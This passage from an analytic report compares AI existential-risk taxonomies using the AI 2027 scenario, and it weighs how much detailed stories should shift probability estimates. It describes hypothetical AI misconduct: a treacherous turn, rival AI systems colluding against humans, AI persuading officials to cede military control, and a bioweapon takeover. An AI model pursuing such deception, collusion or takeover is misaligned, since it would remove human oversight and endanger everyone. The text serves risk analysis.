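The last row shows that a scenario's class may be a poor guide to its outcome. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed, which is Plan D. In the slowdown ending, it gives up its lead to work on safety, as in Plan C, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 25 percent and later by 40 percent, as in Plan B. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 50 percent under Plan B and 40 percent under Plan C. By his estimates, a decision like the one in the slowdown ending leads to a takeover at least half the time.

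### Who caused the race ending

Most of the taxonomies classify the race ending under misaligned AI. This ending fits the omnicide taxonomy particularly well. The AI system Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way, and no state, company or individual shares that intention.

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate their class for institutions with a story in which robotics companies are at war with their governments. One company secretly develops biological weapons and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the pathogens from drones and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most humans die within months. The weapons are similar to those in the race ending, but the two stories belong in different classes because different actors intended the killing.

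The race ending also comes close to fitting the class for omnicide by states. In Critch and Tsimerman's story for that class, countries program their drone fleets to attack automatically if an enemy crosses a red line. Each attack crosses another red line, until the fighting kills almost everyone. In AI 2027, Agent-5 persuades American commanders in 2028 to take humans out of the loop, and its Chinese counterpart makes the same argument in Beijing. If their arms race had ended in a war like the one in the story, the deaths would have belonged to this class, even though two AI systems had talked the governments into it.

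Critch and Russell classify risks by asking about a technology's creators, so the type depends on which system in the story one examines. For Agent-4, only Types 3 and 4 fit, because OpenBrain alone is accountable for it, expects it to transform society and does not want to hurt anyone. The Oversight Committee has heard researchers warn of a serious chance of an AI takeover, which suggests Type 4, willful indifference. But OpenBrain's leaders soon convince themselves that their quick fixes have worked. If they sincerely believe this, the case is closer to Type 3, "worse than expected".

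But Consensus-1, which American and Chinese AI systems designed together, does the killing, not Agent-4. If its creators are the two rival governments, no unified group is accountable and the case is Type 1. If its creators are the AI systems, they intended harm and were not really acting for a state, so the race ending would be Type 5, criminal weaponization, a class meant for terrorists and other criminals. Consensus-1 is also hard to place on Chin's dimensions, because it is a single agent that exists only through a deal between two others.

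### Whether the race ending is extinction

Some details in AI 2027 complicate the apparent extinction in its race ending. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, and according to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people actually died. The AI systems also breed human-like creatures, which resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves. These creatures sit in imitation offices and excitedly approve of everything they see.

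Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes the AI systems that settle the solar system in the race ending. On a literal reading, that ending is an existential catastrophe only if replacing humanity with an AI civilisation drastically curtails the potential of Earth's intelligent life. Most people would probably say that it does, but that is a judgement about value. The omnicide taxonomy mostly avoids this judgement because it depends only on whether someone killed almost all humans, though it would still need a rule for whether a stored brain scan counts as a survivor.

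### When a small group rules

The taxonomies disagree more about the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to turn out very well for most people, compared with what they expected in 2025. But even the richest tycoons rank below the "tiny circle" who control the AI systems. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which it mostly uses against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations defuses much of the potential dissent. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 in May 2028, it secretly instructs the system to improve the public's opinion of AI.

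Suppose the Oversight Committee used these tools to rule permanently:

- *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* would count this as stable totalitarianism and therefore as a source of existential risk.
- Grey and Segerie would also call it existential, since their examples include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.
- Critch and Tsimerman would have no class for it unless the committee killed almost everyone.
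- Stix and colleagues would have no class for it either, because the AI systems would be obeying the people in charge of them.

The last two schemes may be justified in leaving it out, since they set out to classify killings and losses of control over AI, but neither is a complete list of existential catastrophes.

The schemes that include the dictatorship differ on its cause. Grey and Segerie list the concentration of power under systemic risk, which they define as harm that no single actor intended. If committee members deliberately seized power, the cause would be misuse. In Critch and Russell's tree, the category depends on whether the committee acts for a state, which is unclear because the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

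The slowdown ending can go wrong without anyone seizing power. By 2029 people can see that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies. AI 2027 compares this to a country that lives on oil revenue, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Most people live on a basic income or makeshift government jobs. This closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence.

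Two less familiar classes of risk also match parts of AI 2027. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* includes a "lame future", in which people lock in poor choices because they have not thought them through. In AI 2027, the committee wonders whether the AI's rules should serve all humans or only Americans, and mostly avoids deciding. Grey and Segerie mention "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing meaningful to do. The same worry appears in AI 2027, which describes a possible society of "superconsumers" who spend their lives on entertainment.

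Kokotajlo and colleagues draw a parallel between the two endings with the term "Conditioners," C. S. Lewis's name for a group with the power to shape all later generations as it pleases. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. A taxonomy that sorted futures by who has this power would put the endings in neighboring categories, one for AI systems and one for small human groups.

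### Race pressure as a cause or an amplifier

When the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore classify the race ending under both AI race and rogue AIs, while Grey and Segerie would classify it only under misalignment and treat competition as an amplifier.

*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* treats conflict much as Grey and Segerie treat their amplifiers. It counts a war as a risk factor if the war weakens cooperation, and as a source of existential risk if the war itself causes extinction or permanent collapse. The post's author admitted in reply to a reader that this boundary is fuzzy. Critch and Tsimerman's classes have no place for race pressure because they depend on who wanted to kill, not on why a developer rushed.

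AI 2027 better fits the view that a race amplifies other risks. The race continues in the slowdown ending, where the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", but humans keep control because the American AI is aligned. In the race ending, competition leaves no time to deal with a misaligned system. The race makes catastrophe more likely in both endings but does not cause it without misalignment.

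In the Production Web, unlike in AI 2027, competition among companies is the main cause of the disaster. People may therefore see competition as an amplifier if they have AI 2027 in mind, but want a separate class for it if they are thinking of the Production Web.

The AI 2040 team's argument for slowing down also resembles the amplifier view. According to Axios, the team expects a slower timeline to reduce several problems at once: loss of control, governments with too little time to respond, concentrated power and massive job losses.

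### Whether any class depends on AI 2027

Critch and Tsimerman list AI 2027, Grey and Segerie retell it, and Stix and colleagues use one of its endings as a data point, but none of them derives a class from it.

Without AI 2027, the chart by Stix and colleagues would have eleven scenarios instead of twelve. Three would still be cases of human extinction, with the same score. The boundary of that class would not move either, because it comes from the general idea of an existential catastrophe.

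Grey and Segerie's misalignment class also covers the events of the race ending, without drawing on the scenario. They describe a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue its real goals. It might then attack suddenly, perhaps with engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons, or gradually steer governments and markets while seeming to serve people. They cite a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the sudden attack. The race ending combines the two, with more than two years of steering followed by an attack.

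The taxonomies' classes would not change if the dates in AI 2027 proved wrong. In Critch and Tsimerman's own story about robotics companies, AI companies automate most of their research in 2025. That did not happen, but their class for institutions is unaffected because a company could still intend to kill. Stix and colleagues priced extinction using the world's wealth in 2025, so their figure does not depend on when the scenario places extinction. Only the retelling of the scenario in Grey and Segerie's appendix would become out of date.

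Dates affect how likely a class is. If AI progress stalled for decades, Cappelen and colleagues' technical plateau would become a more plausible way to survive. Dates matter even more to AI 2040, because its team now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, two years before the deal in Plan A. If the team is right, governments can no longer carry out Plan A on its original schedule, though they could still try to make a deal earlier or under worse conditions.

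Chin and Jedlička fit the same pattern. Chin uses an unnamed fictional scenario to illustrate one pathway but draws none of the seven dimensions from it. Jedlička cites AI 2027 but bases the proposed branching futures on other factors, such as social resistance.

AI 2027 suggests a class that the taxonomies lack, collusion between rival AI systems. In both endings, the Chinese AI secretly makes a deal with its American rival. In the race ending the two systems work together against all humans, and in the slowdown ending the Chinese system betrays only China. Dung's proposed addition to Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories depends on powerful AI systems holding each other back, which they would not do if they could agree to divide the gains. Chin's "multi-agent" value covers such a deal, but also trading algorithms that crash a market by accident. Collusion would call for its own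 precautions, such as monitoring how the systems communicate, and a separate class for it would be just as useful if every date in AI 2027 were wrong.

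## What a detailed scenario can and cannot show about a class of risk

None of the main taxonomies takes its classes from AI 2027, but the scenario may still help people see how a kind of disaster might happen and where someone could interrupt it. Many readers will also use it to judge how likely that kind of disaster is, and the detail can mislead them about this.

### How a story answers "But how?"

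Someone who doubts that software could overpower humanity needs to see only one workable route to accept that it could, but an abstract argument can skip the difficult parts of that route. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists what an AI system might need to gain the power it seeks, including secrecy, money, computing power, human helpers and automated factories. He does this partly to show how many obstacles there are, such as the billions of dollars a chip factory costs and the difficulty of hiding large-scale manufacturing.

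In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI systems avoid this problem. They don't have to hide their factories because the American and Chinese governments want the factories built and open special economic zones for them. A reader may find this implausible but can now see that the takeover in the story depends on it. If both governments refused to let AI direct the construction, the AI systems would need a different plan.

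Writing out the steps can also reveal assumptions to the author. The AI 2040 team, for example, found that its plan needed verification technology that didn't exist. Each step still has to be possible, though. In AI 2027, biological weapons kill almost everyone, but the story itself is not evidence that they could.

### Which step a critic rejects

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by four RAND researchers who had language models draft most of the text, gives both sides of the dispute about scenarios. Supporters think specific milestones force critics to name the steps they find implausible, while sceptics think a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole.

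The RAND researchers trace most disagreement about AGI to three questions. A sceptic on each would reject a different part of AI 2027.

| Question | Sceptical answer | What the sceptic would reject in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Will scaling up existing methods produce AGI? | No, they lack something basic, such as a model of the world | OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027 |
| How fast will AI improve after it reaches human level? | Shortages of data, hardware or ideas could hold it back for a decade or more | AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months |
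| How fast will AI change the economy? | Regulation, public opposition and slow construction could delay it for decades | Factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028 |

Some of these objections weaken the scenario more than others. If AI stops improving before or soon after it reaches human level, Agent-5 never exists and the takeover can't happen as described. Slow construction matters less, because senior officials already depend on Agent-5 in December 2027, before the robot factories open. It might delay the killing without returning control to humans. The RAND researchers note that some people find fast progress in the laboratory especially worrying when change outside it is slow, because outsiders would see little of what was happening.

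A dated story also contains predictions that people can check. A correct prediction is evidence for a class of disaster only if it was more likely to come true in futures with that disaster than in futures without it. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 10 percent chance. A scenario then predicts that a developer will catch its best model sabotaging safety research, which happens in 60 percent of futures with a takeover and 20 percent of futures without one. If the forecast comes true, the estimate should rise to

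(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 percent.

Most of the predictions that the AI 2027 team has graded so far, such as the one about revenue, give little reason to change the estimate. Even a good record on them might not carry over to the later part of the scenario. The RAND researchers warn that forecasters can do well on precise short-term questions and badly on vague long-term ones.

### What each extra step costs

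The conjunction rule of probability theory states that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Adding a step to a scenario can never make it more probable, and nearly always makes it less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent per step, the chance is about 11 percent. A reader could find every step likely and not notice that the whole scenario probably won't happen.

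AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, and its authors thought many of the details improbable, so the chance that events will match all of it is tiny. The same is true of any equally detailed story about the future, including one in which nothing goes wrong.

People often judge a more detailed description to be more probable, though adding detail can't make it so. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. Tversky and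 Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Training made it less common, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it in a version of the test where people rated each statement.

Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and people seem to judge probability by resemblance. A plausible cause can have a similar effect in stories about the future. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some participants saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

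| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

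These figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates. The forecasters rated a diplomatic break together with an invasion as more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break alone, although the two together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

A more charitable explanation is that forecasters who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland had some reason to give a higher estimate after reading about one. Each participant saw only one version, so the mistake would lie with those who saw the outcome alone and failed to imagine how it could come about. This can't explain the Linda result, because those students saw both options side by side.

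The same doubt applies to someone whose estimate of AI takeover rises after reading AI 2027. They may have been swayed by vivid detail or learned about a route they had overlooked, and the rise alone doesn't show which. Asking them for two probabilities would help, one for a takeover like the one in the story and one for any takeover. The wording of the question might matter too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, a claim Collins examines in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A forecaster could ask how many of 1,000 possible futures contain any AI takeover, and how many of those resemble AI 2027.

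### Many routes to one outcome

The conjunction rule is a good reason to doubt a particular story but a weak reason to doubt the class it belongs to, because a class contains many stories. Suppose every possible AI takeover has one decisive step, and someone sorts takeovers by that step, so each falls in only one row. The percentages here are invented.

| Decisive step | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI systems persuade officials to hand over power | 6% |
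| They seize control of automated armed forces | 5% |
| They come to own most of the economy | 4% |
| They use or threaten to use a biological weapon | 3% |
| Anything else | 2% |
| **Any AI takeover** | **20%** |

The race ending of AI 2027 fits in the top row. Suppose this exact story has a 0.01 percent chance of happening. If a critic proved it impossible, the chance of a takeover would fall from 20 percent to 19.99 percent. Ruling out the whole top row would lower that chance to 14/94, or about 15 percent.

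The percentages add up to 20 only because the rows exclude each other. Lists of reasons to worry about AI usually contain items that overlap. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one argument that AI systems with bad goals will gain power because they are so competent, and another that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other species. Both could describe the same event. AI Impacts warns that its arguments often don't point to independent scenarios.

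Routes can also share a step. Suppose all five rows require a misaligned AI system, there is a 25 percent chance that one exists, and takeover follows 80 percent of the time if it does. The total is again 20 percent. If better training cut the chance of misalignment to 5 percent, every row would shrink and the total would fall to 4 percent. A critic of AI 2027 who wants to show that takeover is unlikely should therefore look for steps that other routes also need. OpenBrain's inability to check its systems' goals is probably one of them. The theft of Agent-2 and the choice of weapon matter much less outside this story.

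A class of risk is not likely just because many routes lead to it. A thousand routes with a chance of one in a million each add up to only 0.1 percent, and many routes also lead to a safe future. But people may tend to underestimate such classes. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios rate an outcome that follows from one series of likely steps, such as a careful plan succeeding, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A reader of AI 2027 could overestimate the chance of the particular takeover it describes and still underestimate the chance of takeover in general.

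### Carlsmith's six premises

A short argument with a probability for each step is a middle option between a detailed story and a single number. Carlsmith uses six premises to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
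| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Close to certain |

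Carlsmith's first five probabilities multiply to 5.4 percent, and his overall estimate in April 2021 was about 5 percent. He raised that estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

An increase of that size doesn't require a dramatic change of mind. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12.7 percent. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain would get 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or 10.4 percent, without becoming more pessimistic about alignment.

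Carlsmith's premises are much more general than the steps of AI 2027. The race ending would make all six true, but so would countless other stories, including ones with many competing AI systems. This makes the argument better suited to estimating a probability, though it still has some of the weaknesses of a long story. He discusses two biases:

- People find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. They may treat the premises as less connected than they are and arrive at too low a figure.
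- People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the answer can fall simply because an author has split the argument into more premises. Ten steps at 99 percent each give 90 percent overall, but an estimator who never goes above 90 percent per step will get 35.

To reduce the second problem, Carlsmith also restated the argument with fewer premises. He warns against using too few, since a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

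A more basic objection is that multiplying the premises gives the probability of only one type of route to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees and calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. It excludes, for example, cases where people build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or where a system seeks power despite lacking one of the abilities in the first premise. But he thinks the premises capture his main uncertainties, and he would be much less worried if one of them proved false.

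A low figure from Carlsmith's argument would not mean that existential risk from AI is low overall, because other classes of risk would remain. Even if AI systems never sought power, terrorists could still use them to make a virus, and a small group could still use them to rule everyone else. The survival-story calculation has the opposite fault, since it leaves out unfamiliar ways to survive.

The whole picture also strikes Carlsmith as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

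### Whether one story crowds out the others

People can judge part of a class to be larger than the whole when examples of that part are easier to think of. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. They asked others about seven-letter words with *n* as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter. AI 2027 might similarly lead people to think of AI risk as one company losing control of one system, because they can picture that case most easily.

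The taxonomies show little sign of this so far. The effect on politicians and the public could be larger, but no study seems to have measured it.

The RAND researchers describe AI 2027 as the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up current methods will lead to AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They advise decision-makers to test their plans against other views too. In CFG's *Plateau* scenario, for example, American investment stalls and the most important work in 2027 is on smaller, cheaper models that run locally. A government that had prepared only to supervise one giant American company would have little influence over those models.

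Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the RAND researchers recommend treating AI scenarios the same way. They would prioritize plausible, serious scenarios that lack adequate preparation. By that standard, a lesser-known scenario may need further work more than the best-known one, whose fame may already have attracted attention and money.

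Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving, and chip companies then used it as a target. A story about an AI race between the United States and China could encourage the two governments to race, or it could frighten them into an agreement. In either case, later events would be a poor test of whether the forecast was sound.

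### Whether stories about AI risk change people's minds

No published experiment appears to have tested how reading AI 2027 affects people's beliefs. The closest evidence, from studies of a public event, short arguments and other scenarios, is mixed.

The largest changes came at an event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people surveyed before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised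 it.

These people had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Soares also co-wrote the book. The results suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, but they don't show how long the change lasted or whether concrete stories contributed to it.

An AI Impacts survey of about 570 people found a much smaller effect, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Arguments for AI risk raised people's estimates by an average of 1.3 percent when presented without counterarguments. With counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so an effect this small is hard to interpret.

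A scenario with an early date may not alarm readers much more than one with a late date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read short texts with different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten their jobs. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was distant. The experiment was about unemployment, though, and people might react differently to a date for human extinction.

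A story may also affect what people think others will do. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot study in which 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first read about an imaginary national crisis caused by AI. Reading about the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

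More detail may not make a story more convincing. *The As-If Machine* (2026) studied people who worked with an AI system to write scenarios about how policy risks might affect their own lives. It warns that a detail can stop fitting as the story develops and make the whole story less credible. It also cites earlier research in which stories about individual cases did little to change attitudes towards systems. Readers of AI 2027 might similarly blame OpenBrain's executives and give little thought to the competition that pressured them.

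A direct way to test whether one vivid story raises concern about AI in general, or only about disasters that resemble it, is to assign people at random to different readings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did this with AI experts, using readings that included a vivid scenario of the near future, a summary of fears about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. A study of AI 2027 could use the same design, add a group that reads a story about gradual disempowerment, and ask all participants to estimate the chance of each story and of each class of risk.
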